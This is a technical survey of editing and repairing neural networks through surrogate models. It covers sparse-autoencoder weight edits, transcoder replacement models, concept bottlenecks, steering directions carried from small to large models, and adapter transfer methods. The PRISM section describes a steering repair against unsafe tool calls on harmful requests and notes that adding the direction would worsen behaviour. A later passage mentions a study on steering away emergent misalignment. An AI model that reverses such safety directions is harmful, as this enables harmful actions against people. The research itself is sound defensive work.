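In an invented example with three activations, the "church" feature has decoder entries of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Suppressing it with α = 1 multiplies the weights by 0.1, 0.9 and 1. A photograph showing both a church and a golf ball has activations of 3, 1 and 2.

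| | Weight from activation 1 | Weight from activation 2 | Weight from activation 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church, before | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Church, after | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Golf ball, before | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Golf ball, after | −0.1 | 1.8 | 1 | 3.5 |

In a real photograph of a church and a golf ball, Flovik changed the model's answer from "church" to "golf ball" by either suppressing the church feature or strengthening the golf ball feature. On the test set, suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero with little effect on the other nine classes. The same edit worked on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

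On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, strong edits had larger side effects. The autoencoder found fewer features that belonged to a single class. One feature, for example, responded to babies, boys and girls. Steering with the same features gave nearly the same results, so Flovik attributes the larger side effects to the autoencoder rather than the weight-editing method.

Suppressing a feature that several classes share can also reveal unexpected dependencies. When Flovik suppressed a feature for towers, accuracy fell on petrol pumps, some of which are old and column-shaped, but hardly changed on churches. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, apparently because the classifier had learned to treat towers as evidence against a chain saw.

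How completely an edit works also depends on the batch size used to fine-tune the original classifier. With batches of 8 to 16 images, Flovik could reduce accuracy to nearly zero on every class. With batches of 64 to 128, it could fully suppress only some classes. The example above shows how suppression can be incomplete. No value of α can reduce the church logit below 1, because the third activation also supports "church" and the feature does not involve that activation.

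SALVE's main advantage is that its edits are permanent, so the edited model needs no extra software. In the Imagenette tests, steering and an adapted version of ROME, an existing weight-editing method, also reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero with few side effects. The experiments ran on a single workstation.

However, making a classifier unable to recognise churches demonstrates control, much like the bridge experiments. Flovik did not correct a mistake that the classifier made by itself. The edit also changes only how the last layer combines features, so rescaling that layer cannot separate two objects that an earlier layer fails to distinguish.

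### Replacement models and their error terms

Features in a single layer don't show how a model gets from one layer to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, addresses this with a *replacement model*, which keeps the original's attention blocks but replaces its MLP blocks with *transcoders*. A transcoder learns to produce the output of an MLP block from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Here, each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of several later ones. The researchers then trace which features influence which others and show the result as a graph.

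Transcoders reproduce the original's outputs imperfectly, and small errors build up over many layers. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add an *error term* at each layer and token, equal to the original block's output minus the transcoders' output. They also hold the attention patterns at their values from the original's run. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

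The error terms would produce this exact match even if every feature were wrong, so the match does not show that the features explain the output. It is also little help in predicting how the original will respond to an edit. Suppose one output of a late block in the original is 5.0 and the transcoders' features account for 4.2 of it, leaving an error term of 0.8. An engineer switches off a feature in an early layer, and the late features' contribution falls to 2.2. The replacement model still adds 0.8 and predicts 3.0. But in the original, the computation behind the 0.8 also receives changed inputs. If it now contributes −0.5, the real output is 1.7. The original's attention patterns may also shift, while the replacement model keeps them fixed.

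Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by intervening in the original model. They add or subtract a multiple of the vector that a feature contributes to the activations while the model runs, then see whether later features and the final answer change as the graph predicts. The graph can suggest which feature to edit, but the edit still has to be tested in the original model.

Gao and colleagues point out two further limits of this approach. It does not fully explain why an attention head attends to some tokens rather than others. The connections between features are also noisy when researchers look for them across all inputs, so they must analyse each prompt separately to get a clear graph. An edit based on one graph may therefore fail on the next prompt. A bridged sparse model has one set of connections for all prompts but takes far more computing to train.

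### The part of the original that an edit cannot reach

The error terms are an example of an unmodelled remainder. The hybrid model in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) is a simpler example, in which an engineer can see the remainder separately.

A *concept bottleneck* makes a classifier base its decisions on a list of named concepts, such as "dog" or "pillow". Older versions required training a network around the concepts. The post-hoc version keeps all of a trained classifier except its last layer. It measures how strongly each concept is present in the activations and uses a linear function of those measurements to choose a class. A person can then edit the classifier by changing a concept's weight.

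A list of concepts rarely captures all the useful information in the activations, so accuracy can fall. The hybrid version adds a second route to the answer, which reads the activations directly:

logit = g(concepts) + r(activations)

Yuksekgonul and colleagues first fit the concept layer g, then freeze it and train the residual path r to correct its mistakes. This recovers accuracy, but editing g does not change r.

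Suppose the training photographs of beds often included dogs, and the classifier mistakes a sofa with a dog on it for a bed. The concept layer gives "pillow" a weight of 2 and "dog" a weight of 1.5 for the class "bed". The sofa photograph scores 0.2 for pillow and 1 for dog, so the concept layer contributes 1.9. The residual path adds 0.9, of which 0.7 is also due to the dog. The logit for "bed" is therefore 2.8, compared with 1.2 for "sofa".

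The engineer sets the weight of "dog" to zero. The concept layer now contributes 0.4 to the logit for "bed", but the residual path still contributes 0.9, so "bed" wins by 1.3 to 1.2. Dogs had added 2.2 to the logit, and the edit removed only 1.5 of it. The other 0.7 comes through the residual path, so anyone who looked only at the edited concept layer would have wrongly concluded that dogs no longer mattered. Removing that 0.7 too would have lowered the logit for "bed" to 0.6 and corrected the answer.

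The residual path may have learned about dogs because the "dog" measurement misses some of them, such as dogs seen from behind. It could also rely on things that often appear with dogs, such as leads and baskets. A small residual path is not necessarily safe, because its contribution could average close to zero over all photographs but be large for photographs with dogs. Similarly, high average fidelity can hide a failure on the inputs that a fix concerns.

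The engineer can check this by comparing photographs that are alike except for the dog and recording how much r changes. If it changes a lot, one remedy is to collect photographs in which dogs appear as often with beds as with sofas, and retrain r on them. Removing r would also work, but the model would lose the accuracy that r was added to recover.

With bridges and sparse autoencoders, the remainder is harder to isolate. A dense model might store the type of quotation mark in two places, only one of which the sparse model represents. An edit to the sparse model would then change one copy, and the unchanged copy would counteract the edit. This could explain the weaker result for the colon, but an inaccurate decoder or a badly chosen node could equally explain it. One way to tell would be to replace the dense model's activations at the same point with the ones it has for "while True". If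 that reliably produced a colon and the translated edit did not, the problem would be the bridge or the choice of node. If even the full replacement had little effect, the dense model would have to be getting the information from elsewhere, such as another token or an earlier block's output that the edit did not change.

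## Carrying a steering direction from a small model to a larger one

Gao and colleagues had to train a sparse model before they could build their bridges. If the surrogate is an existing smaller model from the same family, an engineer can skip that step. The engineer finds a steering direction in the smaller model and fits only a map that translates it into the larger one.

### Why a direction cannot be copied

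A steering direction has one number for each activation at the chosen layer. Google's Gemma 2 has 2,304 activations per layer in its 2-billion-parameter version and 3,584 in its 9-billion-parameter version, so a direction from the smaller model has too few numbers for the larger one. Even between models of equal size, a copied direction might not work, because nothing in their training makes separately trained models store the same information in the same positions. For example, the 17th activation might respond to French in one model and to question marks in another.

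Variants of a single base model are an exception. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers copied steering vectors unchanged between the ordinary, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and between similar variants of other models. Most of the vectors improved the receiving model's mathematical performance.

### Fitting a linear map

The engineer runs both models on the same inputs and records the activations at one layer of each. With h_S for the small model's activations and h_L for the large model's, regression finds a matrix W and a constant vector b such that

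h_L ≈ W h_S + b

Researchers usually use ridge regression, which also penalises large entries in W so that the map doesn't fit noise. The inputs don't need to show the unwanted behaviour.

A steering direction d is a difference between two sets of activations, so the constant cancels:

(W(h_S + d) + b) − (W h_S + b) = W d

Suppose the small model has two activations, the large model has three, and W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the rows give

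- 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6
- 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6
- 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4

The result, (0.6, 1.6, 1.4), has a length of √4.88, or about 2.21. Dividing the vector by its length gives (0.27, 0.72, 0.63), which has length one. The engineer then chooses how large a multiple of this vector to add or subtract in the large model.

Keeping the constant b would change the direction. If b were (2, 0, 0), the direction above would become (2.6, 1.6, 1.4) before scaling, and its reverse would become (1.4, −1.6, −1.4). These are not opposites, so adding one would not undo the other. The error is small only if b is small compared with W d. *PRISM* leaves the constant out, but the formula in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* keeps it.

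An engineer can also fit a map without running either model. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted one between the vectors that two models use to score possible next tokens. It carried steering directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter version, where most had effects similar to the originals. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) had already used a map between word vectors to carry a steering matrix from GPT-2 Large to models with up to 6 billion parameters.

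### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* proposes that a linear map exists, at least approximately, between some layer of one model and some layer of the other if the two models share a tokenizer (the procedure that splits text into tokens) and learned from the same data.

The argument assumes a common set of features, of which each model stores a compressed version. Let P_S and P_L be the matrices that compress the common features into the small and large models' activations. If an input activates the same features equally strongly in both models, the map is

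W = P_L P_S⁺

where P_S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of P_S, the closest thing to a reversal when compression has lost information. The map first reconstructs the common features as well as it can and then compresses them for the large model. The shared training data makes it plausible that both models learned the same features. The shared tokenizer lets the engineer pair their activations token by token.

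The loss in compression also limits what an engineer can carry over. A linear map from the small model's 2,304 activations can reach at most 2,304 of the larger Gemma model's 3,584 dimensions, so it misses anything the larger model represents only in the other dimensions.

The researchers fitted maps from Gemma 2B to 9B on 10 million tokens of text. They tested the maps on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as narcissism and openness. For each question, they measured the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, once with a direction carried over from the small model and once with a direction found in the large model. The average correlation between the two measurements ranged from 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the trait. In a separate test on refusals, the carried direction had about the same effect as the large model's own direction.

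The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Both runs use the same 9B model on the same questions, so at zero strength the results are identical and the correlation is 1. High correlations at other strengths may partly reflect how the model would have answered without steering. The average squared differences were small, between 0.005 and 0.096, but hard to judge without knowing how far steering moved the answers. The researchers also note that Oozeer and colleagues, working on the same problem at the time, had mixed or negative results with maps of this kind.

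### Reducing unsafe tool calls

*PRISM* tests a repair on models that have access to simulated workplace tools and receive harmful requests, such as one to exclude job applicants who went to public school. A model can refuse in words and still propose the tool call, so the researchers count valid calls that advance the harmful request, regardless of the accompanying text.

To find the direction, the researchers took 35 scenarios in five languages and sampled four responses to each from the small model. They weighted each request by its share of unsafe responses minus the average share. If the average is 25%, a request with 50% unsafe responses gets a weight of 0.25 and one with none gets −0.25. They then multiplied the activations for each request by its weight and averaged the results. The resulting direction points towards unsafe calls, so the repair subtracts it.

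They fitted each map on 1,024 harmless requests and used 512 more to choose its settings. Before the regression, they reduced each model's activations to the 256 directions in which they varied most. They tuned the steering strength on 17 further scenarios and rejected any setting that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool use by more than 5 points.

The final test had 40 scenarios and 800 responses per setting, without a system instruction to refuse harmful requests. A direction from the 8-billion-parameter (8B) version of Ministral-3 cut the share of unsafe responses in the 14B version from 18.6% to 10.9%. A direction from the 8B version of Llama-3.1 cut the share in the 70B version from 48.4% to 13.0%. On responses the researchers could compare, the average reductions were 7.65 points for Ministral and 35.15 points for Llama. On 914 legitimate tasks that required a tool, accuracy fell by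 0.77 points in Ministral and did not change in Llama.

The researchers found no usable setting for Qwen3.5-27B because the model made no relevant calls in the 340 responses they used for tuning, so there was nothing to reduce. The repair therefore remains untested on Qwen and has not been shown to fail there.

A map's error in predicting activations seems to be a poor guide to how well the repair will work. On fresh inputs, the error was 0.595 for Llama and 0.252 for Ministral. The reduction to 256 directions had also discarded 58% of the Llama direction's squared length. Yet the Llama repair removed about 73% of unsafe calls, while the Ministral repair removed about 41%. The models differed in other ways, including steering strength, but high prediction error alone isn't enough reason to reject a map.

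### Directions found in the large model itself

The researchers also estimated directions directly in the large models. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative strength means they subtracted the direction.

| Large model | Source of the direction | Strength | Unsafe calls | Accuracy on legitimate tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | Small model | −1 | −7.65 | −0.77 |
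| | Large model, same strength | −1 | −10.54 | −3.39 |
| | Large model, separately tuned | −0.25 | −2.76 | −0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Small model | −4 | −35.15 | 0.00 |
| | Large model | −4 | −29.92 | +0.44 |

Neither the carried direction nor the model's own direction is clearly better. For Ministral, the carried direction did better when the researchers tuned each direction's strength separately, but at equal strength it had only 73% of the effect of the model's own. For Llama, the carried direction was ahead by about 5 points, with an uncertainty interval of 0.08 to 12.40.

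Three random directions changed the unsafe share in the large models by at most 1.63 points, so the repair is more than the effect of a random disturbance, but it may not be specific to harm. The researchers built another direction from whether the model called any tool in response to the harmful requests. It lowered unsafe calls by 28.41 points in Llama and by 10.29 in Ministral, which is more than the carried direction achieved there. A direction built from shuffled labels also lowered them by 17.55 points in Llama, but raised them by 6.78 in Ministral.

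The carried directions may therefore work mainly by making the models less likely to use tools on requests like these. That could still be an acceptable repair, since legitimate tool use barely got worse. However, the legitimate tasks came from a general benchmark in English, so an engineer should also test permissible requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as filtering applicants by a required qualification.

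The size of the Llama result depends heavily on which language model labelled the responses, and no human checked the labels. DeepSeek's labels gave the 35.15-point drop reported above, Claude's gave 38.62 points and Grok's only 12.38. Claude and Grok disagreed on 59% of the calls that both examined, but they differed much less on the share of unsafe calls that the repair removed. Claude counted 429 unsafe calls before the repair and 120 after, a drop of 72%, while Grok counted 146 and 47, a drop of 68%. The evidence is therefore better for a large relative reduction than for any particular number of points.

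All of these figures are for proposed tool calls. The researchers ran the tools only with the small models, in simulated environments. In those runs, the repair lowered the share of tasks with a harmful action from 59.5% to 41.75% in Llama-3.1-8B but had no clear effect in Ministral-3-8B.

The same method can also make a model's behaviour worse if someone adds the direction instead of subtracting it.

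### Labels from a 4-bit copy

A well-behaved model may produce too few unsafe responses to estimate a direction. *PRISM* therefore tried labels from a compressed copy of each small model, which stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. It used the copy's responses to the same requests to compute the weights for estimating the direction, but took the activations from the 16-bit model and applied the direction there.

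The copy's labels worked about as well as the model's own. In Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe calls fell by 25.10 points with the copy's labels and by 26.51 with the model's. In Ministral-3-8B, they fell by 5.62 points with the copy's labels and by 6.01 with the model's, though the 5.62-point reduction is statistically uncertain.

Compression increased the number of unsafe responses from 28 to 56 out of about 700 in Qwen and from 98 to 188 in Ministral, but reduced it from 459 to 371 in Llama. The extra unsafe examples help most when data is scarce. With only eight groups of related scenarios, the researchers could not compute a direction for Qwen in 12.2% of trials using its own labels, compared with 1.1% using the compressed copy's labels. They never carried a direction based on the copy's labels to a larger model, so it is unknown whether the two savings combine.

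### A test across four sizes

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, carried a direction much further, from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to versions with 8, 30 and 235 billion. The behaviour to be repaired was repeated checking in step-by-step reasoning, which often lengthens an answer without changing it. Vitenko trained one model to describe the small model's activations in words and another to turn descriptions back into activations. He then took descriptions of activations from just before the small model started rechecking its work, and edited them to predict the next step of the solution instead. The direction was the average change in activations that these edits produced.

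On 400 mathematics questions, the carried direction shortened the larger models' output by 30–35% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output longer. Directions that Vitenko built directly in the 8B and 30B models shortened it somewhat less, by about 26%, but he built them by a different method. For a fairer comparison, he also used that method in the 1.7B model and carried the resulting direction to the 8B model. That direction shortened the output by 22.0%, about 82% of the 26.7% reduction from the 8B model's own direction.

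The side effects also appeared in the larger models. On hard competition problems, accuracy fell by 7.0 points in the small model and by 3.2 to 5.6 points in the larger ones. Vitenko suggests that steering may suppress checks that would have caught real mistakes, although his tests don't separate this from other effects.

### Transfers between families

Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers and training data, so the hypothesis gives less reason to expect a good map. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Because the tokenizers split text differently, they paired only the activations at the last token of each text. To compare directions fairly, they set the strength of each one so that all of them disturbed predictions on unrelated text by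 the same amount.

For truthfulness and sentiment, the carried directions had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own directions. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which Sadeghi and Becker fitted on neutral text and which predicted activations less well on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. An engineer could try fitting the maps on additional harmless text about the same subject as the fault.

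Detecting a behaviour transferred more reliably than changing it. A *probe* is a direction that turns activations into a score for how strongly something is present. Carried probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's performance above chance. However, they need a different translation. If M maps the large model's activations to the small model's and w is the small model's probe, then

w · h_S ≈ w · (M h_L + c) = (Mᵀw) · h_L + w · c

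so the engineer has to use Mᵀw, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. A good probe can also be a poor steering direction. Within a single model, the best probe for truthfulness had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the simple difference between average activations.

The type of map may matter too. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) carried directions from Gemma to Llama. An orthogonal map, which preserves lengths and angles, scored within 5.6 points of Llama's own directions on the paper's measure of steering, while linear regression did worse.

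*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Of 12 directions carried between models, 6 substantially reduced misaligned behaviour, but none passed the controls for specificity, whereas directions found within each model did. The researchers think the target models were probably just sensitive to being disturbed in that region of activation space. Measuring only the drop in misaligned behaviour would have made six transfers look successful.

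*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Agarwal, 2026) compared all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The success rate was 71.0% with directions carried over from another model, 68.0% with the models' own directions and 65.7% at baseline. The advantage of the carried directions was not statistically significant. Since even the models' own directions barely beat the baseline, the test provides little evidence about whether directions transfer.

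### What the small model saves

The engineer needs access to the large model's internals at every stage. *PRISM* used about 2,000 harmless requests to fit and check each map, and another 6,398 responses from each large model for tuning. Estimating a direction directly in the large model would have taken 700 labelled responses. The researchers also chose the layer by training a classifier to predict unsafe calls from the large model's activations, which also requires labelled responses. With those labels available, computing the large model's own direction would have taken little extra work.

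An engineer could avoid some of this work by choosing a layer at the same relative depth in both models, as Vitenko did. Tuning the strength is harder to avoid, because the best setting was 0.75 times the length of the activations for the 8B and 30B models but 1.5 times for the 235B model. At a strength of twice the activation length, the 235B model reached its output limit in 39% of attempts.

Transferring a direction saves more work when the direction is hard to find. Vitenko trained his describing and reconstructing models once, on the smallest Qwen model, and used the resulting direction at three larger sizes. He expects this to take much less work than training them again for each size, but did not measure the difference. A fitted map is also reusable, since each further direction needs only a matrix multiplication and another round of tuning and testing. This makes the small model useful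 for trying out many candidate fixes.

A small model might also supply examples of a fault that is rare in the large one. But if the large model almost never shows the fault, as with Qwen's tool calls, the engineer has too few cases to tune the steering strength or check that the repair works.

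## Carrying a weight change from a surrogate to the original

Unlike a steering direction, a weight change is permanent, and it can make a more complicated fix because it can alter how every layer responds to every input. It is also harder to carry back, because a full weight change has one number for every weight in the model, and the engineer needs to know where each number belongs in the original.

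Carrying a weight change back to the original is easiest when the surrogate is a compressed copy, because every weight that remains in the copy has a known place in the original.

### Tuning the outer layers around a compressed middle

In offsite-tuning, the method of Xiao and colleagues, the surrogate and the original have the same outer layers and differ only in the middle. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the first two and the last two are trainable, and the surrogate keeps 16 of the 44 in between.

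When the model's owner shortens the middle, they always keep the middle's first and last layers. If there is enough computing power, the owner then distils the full middle into the shortened one, penalising the squared difference between their output activations. The data's owner trains only the outer layers, which then go back around the full middle.

Dropping so many layers does less damage than one might expect, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum of activations instead of replacing it. The remaining layers therefore still receive roughly the kind of input they had in training.

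The table gives average accuracy over eight sets of questions, in per cent.

| Model | Middle layers, full and shortened | Untouched original | Tuned surrogate | Original with tuned layers | Direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 44, 16 | 41.9 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 20, 8 | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 28, 18 | 48.5 | 35.6 | 53.0 | – |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 26, 12 | 46.0 | 42.0 | 52.1 | – |

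The tuned layers, once carried back to the original model, recovered 80% of the gain from direct fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL and 88% on OPT-1.3B. Xiao and colleagues lacked the computing power to fine-tune the two larger models directly or to distil their middle layers.

The result is more surprising for the larger models. The tuned surrogate of OPT-6.7B did much worse than the untouched original, yet the layers trained in it improved the original by 4.6 points. Like Liu and colleagues' logit correction, offsite-tuning can work with a surrogate that is bad at the task, as long as the gradients reaching the outer layers are roughly right.

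Distillation can greatly increase how much of the improvement carries over to the original model. Xiao and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, direct fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 20.44 to 13.58. The carried-back layers lowered it to 14.94 with distillation but only to 19.69 without, or 11% of the gain from direct fine-tuning. For OPT-1.3B, the method recovered 89% of that gain even without distillation.

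Direct fine-tuning changed every layer, while offsite-tuning changed only four, so part of the shortfall may come from training fewer layers rather than from using a surrogate.

The 5.6-fold memory reduction for GPT-2 XL also has two sources, because it is the difference between ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model and offsite-tuning combined with LoRA. LoRA on the full model cuts memory from 39.9 to 17.1 gigabytes, and adding the surrogate cuts it to 7.2, a further factor of 2.4.

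Xiao and colleagues also tried compressing the middle with pruning and quantisation (storing each weight in fewer bits). They preferred dropping layers, partly because it left the tuned surrogate clearly worse than the repaired original, so the data's owner would still need the original. An engineer who owns both the model and the data doesn't need that gap and can choose the surrogate that gives the best repair within the available memory.

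### Training an adapter on a pruned copy

Offsite-tuning leaves the trained layers whole. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Train Small, Infer Large*, prune inside the layers, so an adapter trained on the surrogate has the wrong dimensions for the original. Their method, LoRAM, restores the adapter's dimensions after training.

1. Prune the original, for example by removing whole neurons and attention heads that seem to matter least.
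2. Train the pruned copy briefly on general text to repair some of the damage. Zhang and colleagues call this step alignment, but it has nothing to do with human values.
3. If memory is still short, store the copy's weights in 4 bits instead of 16.
4. Freeze the copy and train a LoRA adapter on it.
5. Put zeros into the adapter wherever pruning removed a row or column.
6. Add the adapter's weight change to the original's weights.

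Suppose the rows of a weight matrix are (2, 1, 0), (1, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 2). Pruning removes the second row and the third column, which leaves the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The adapter consists of a column B with entries 1 and 2 and a row A with entries 0.5 and −1. Their product BA has the rows (0.5, −1) and (1, −2). It can't be added to the original matrix because it is 2×2 and the original is 3×3.

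To restore it, the engineer inserts a zero into B where the second row was and one into A where the third column was. B becomes (1, 0, 2) and A becomes (0.5, −1, 0).

| Row | Original weights | Restored change | Merged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.5, −1, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, −2, 0 | 1, −1, 2 |

Every weight that pruning removed comes back with its original value. (Two of Zhang and colleagues' formulas have the positions reversed and would apply the change only to the removed weights, but their description makes the intention clear.)

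The merged model therefore depends partly on weights that were absent while the adapter was training. This helps on average. Zhang and colleagues tried four kinds of pruning on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and for all four, perplexity was lower with the adapter in the original than in the pruned copy. But if the removed weights cause the fault being repaired, the pruned copy may not show it, and training then has nothing to correct. An engineer should check that the fault survives pruning before training the adapter.

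The weights of Llama 2 70B take about 128 gigabytes. One pruned copy takes 40, or 10 after conversion to 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues report the combined saving as a 12.84-fold reduction in parameters, but pruning reduces the number of parameters only 3.2-fold, and the rest of the saving comes from using fewer bits. Storing the unpruned model in 4 bits would take about 32 gigabytes.

Pruning saved memory in these experiments only when it removed whole rows, columns or attention heads. Zhang and colleagues pruned scattered weights by replacing them with zeros, which take up as much memory as the original weights.

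The clearest comparison with ordinary LoRA is on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The unmodified Llama 3.1 70B solved 75.3%. An adapter trained on a pruned, 4-bit copy raised this to 80.4%, which is 93% of the gain from an adapter trained on the full model (80.7%). A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B solved 55.8%.

That result is for one task, and results on other tasks are less informative about transfer. On Llama 2 70B, the same method raised the GSM8K score from 52.0% to 57.2%, but average accuracy on common-sense questions rose only from 68.7% to 69.1%, well within the margin of error. The share of programming problems that the model solved within ten attempts stayed at 58.5%. The training data may not have helped with those tasks, in which case there was no gain to carry back.

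Choosing carefully which parts to prune also mattered less than one might expect. Llama 2 70B scored 57.6% on GSM8K with random pruning, slightly more than with selective pruning, although selective pruning gave clearly lower perplexity. When Zhang and colleagues removed 86% of the parameters, pruning alone raised perplexity to 622, but the original model had a perplexity of about 2.5 with an adapter trained on a copy of that size. Accuracy fell on several tasks at that level of pruning, especially in programming.

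Someone with access to the full model has to prepare the pruned copy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers could do this once and release the copy with the model. For Llama 3.1 70B, about 13 million tokens of general text in step 2 were enough to produce gains, which is very little for language-model training.

### Why a weight change from another model can fail

Like a copied steering direction, a copied weight change can fail because separately trained models store information in different positions. Two small networks show the problem. Both take two non-negative inputs, p and q.

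- In the surrogate, neuron 1 copies p and neuron 2 copies q. The output is 3 × neuron 1 + 1 × neuron 2.
- In the original, neuron 1 copies q and neuron 2 copies p. The output is 1 × neuron 1 + 3 × neuron 2.

The surrogate and the original both compute 3p + q, so they agree on every input. Suppose an engineer wants the output to depend less on p and lowers the surrogate's first output weight from 3 to 1. Adding the same change, (−2, 0), to the original turns its output weights from (1, 3) into (−1, 3), which lowers the weight on q instead of p.

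| Input | Both models before | Surrogate after the fix | Original with the copied change | Original with the change reordered to (0, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2, q = 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| p = 0, q = 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The copied change fails to make the intended correction and alters behaviour that should stay the same. The surrogate's perfect fidelity before the fix did not predict either problem.

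Each layer of a real network may have thousands of neurons to match. Some methods search for the *permutation*, or reordering, that best matches one model's neurons to the other's. But separately trained networks also learn somewhat different things, so there may be no reordering that lines them up exactly.

### Keeping only the changes that suit the original

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, consider an engineer who has fine-tuned one release of a model when a new release with the same architecture comes out. The fine-tuned release is the surrogate and the new one is the original. Their method, GradFix, discards the parts of the weight change that appear harmful in the original, without matching neurons.

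1. Compute the surrogate's weight change.
2. Run a few labelled examples through the original and compute the gradient of the error for each one, without changing any weights. A negative gradient means that raising the weight would reduce the error, and a positive one means that lowering it would.
3. For each weight, let the examples vote on whether it should go up or down.
4. Keep the surrogate's change to that weight if it goes in the winning direction. Otherwise set it to zero.
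5. Multiply the remaining changes by a strength α and add them to the original's weights. Choose α by testing several values on separate labelled examples.

An invented case with three weights and three examples looks like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's change | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Gradients in the original | −1, −2, 5 | −1, −1, −3 | 2, 1, −1 |
| Winning direction | Up | Up | Down |
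| Change kept | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |

Rinaldi and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind cannot increase the error if the signs match those of the average gradient. Voting doesn't always give those signs. For weight 1, the average gradient is about 0.67, so raising the weight would increase the total error on the three examples. The vote is likely to be right only if more than half of individual examples point in the correct direction. In their tests, voting still gave better accuracy than averaging, because one example with a very large gradient can reverse the average's sign.

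The GradFix experiments used CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, and T5, a family of language models. The surrogate and the original always had the same architecture but different training. The CLIP results are averages over five image datasets, including satellite photographs and traffic signs. The T5 results cover five tests of how two pieces of text relate.

| Model | Labelled examples per class | Untouched original | After GradFix | Direct fine-tuning on all the data | Share of the gain recovered |
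|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 1 | 54.4% | 64.5% | 94.7% | 25% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 5 | 54.4% | 67.6% | 94.7% | 33% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1 | 58.5% | 69.7% | 95.3% | 30% |
| T5-base | 50 | 43.5% | 58.5% | 89.4% | 33% |

Adding the surrogate's whole weight change had almost no effect on ViT-B/16, which scored 54.8%, and slightly reduced T5's accuracy. This is to be expected given the permutation problem.

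The surrogate's contribution to the gain is less clear. In one variant, Rinaldi and colleagues kept the size of each of the surrogate's weight changes but took every direction from the original's gradients. On ViT-B/16 this scored 64.2%, almost the same as GradFix's 64.5%. The labelled examples may therefore supply most of the information about which way to move each weight, while the surrogate mainly supplies how far. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same few examples reached only 59.9%, so GradFix uses them better. A good control would take steps of equal size in the directions set by the vote across examples, without any surrogate.

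Better estimates of the directions would help a lot. When Rinaldi and colleagues took the directions from an original they had already fine-tuned on all the data, the filtered change recovered 78% of the gain. An engineer with such a model would not need GradFix, but the result suggests that noisy gradients are a large part of the problem.

Using several surrogates also helps a little. Rinaldi and colleagues fine-tuned five differently trained models on each task, filtered each weight change, and combined them. The original model averaged 67.4% with the combined change. Without filtering, it averaged 39.6%, well below the untouched model.

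### Matching a weight change by its effect on activations

GradFix requires two models of the same shape, so most smaller models from the same family can't serve as the surrogate. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with a method called THESEUS. The method fits maps between the two models' activations, much like the maps used to transfer a steering direction, and uses them to translate the weight change.

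A layer's weight matrix turns incoming activations into outgoing ones, so translating a change to that matrix takes two maps.

1. Run both models on the same inputs, which need no labels, and record the activations that enter and leave each layer.
2. Multiply the two models' incoming activations together to get a table of how strongly each activation in one model varies with each activation in the other. Do the same for the outgoing activations.
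3. From each table, compute the map that best matches the two sets of activations while preserving lengths and angles. This is the *orthogonal Procrustes* problem, which has an exact solution. If a table factors by singular value decomposition into U Σ Vᵀ, the map is U Vᵀ.
4. Translate the surrogate's weight change for that layer and add a multiple of it to the original.

With Δ_S for the surrogate's weight change and T_in and T_out for the two maps, the translated change is

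Δ_O = T_outᵀ Δ_S T_in

Reading from right to left, this converts the original's incoming activations into the surrogate's coordinates, applies the surrogate's change, and converts the result back into the original's coordinates. (The version in the main text of the paper has the transposes in other places and does not fit the stated dimensions, but an intermediate step in its appendix leads to this one.)

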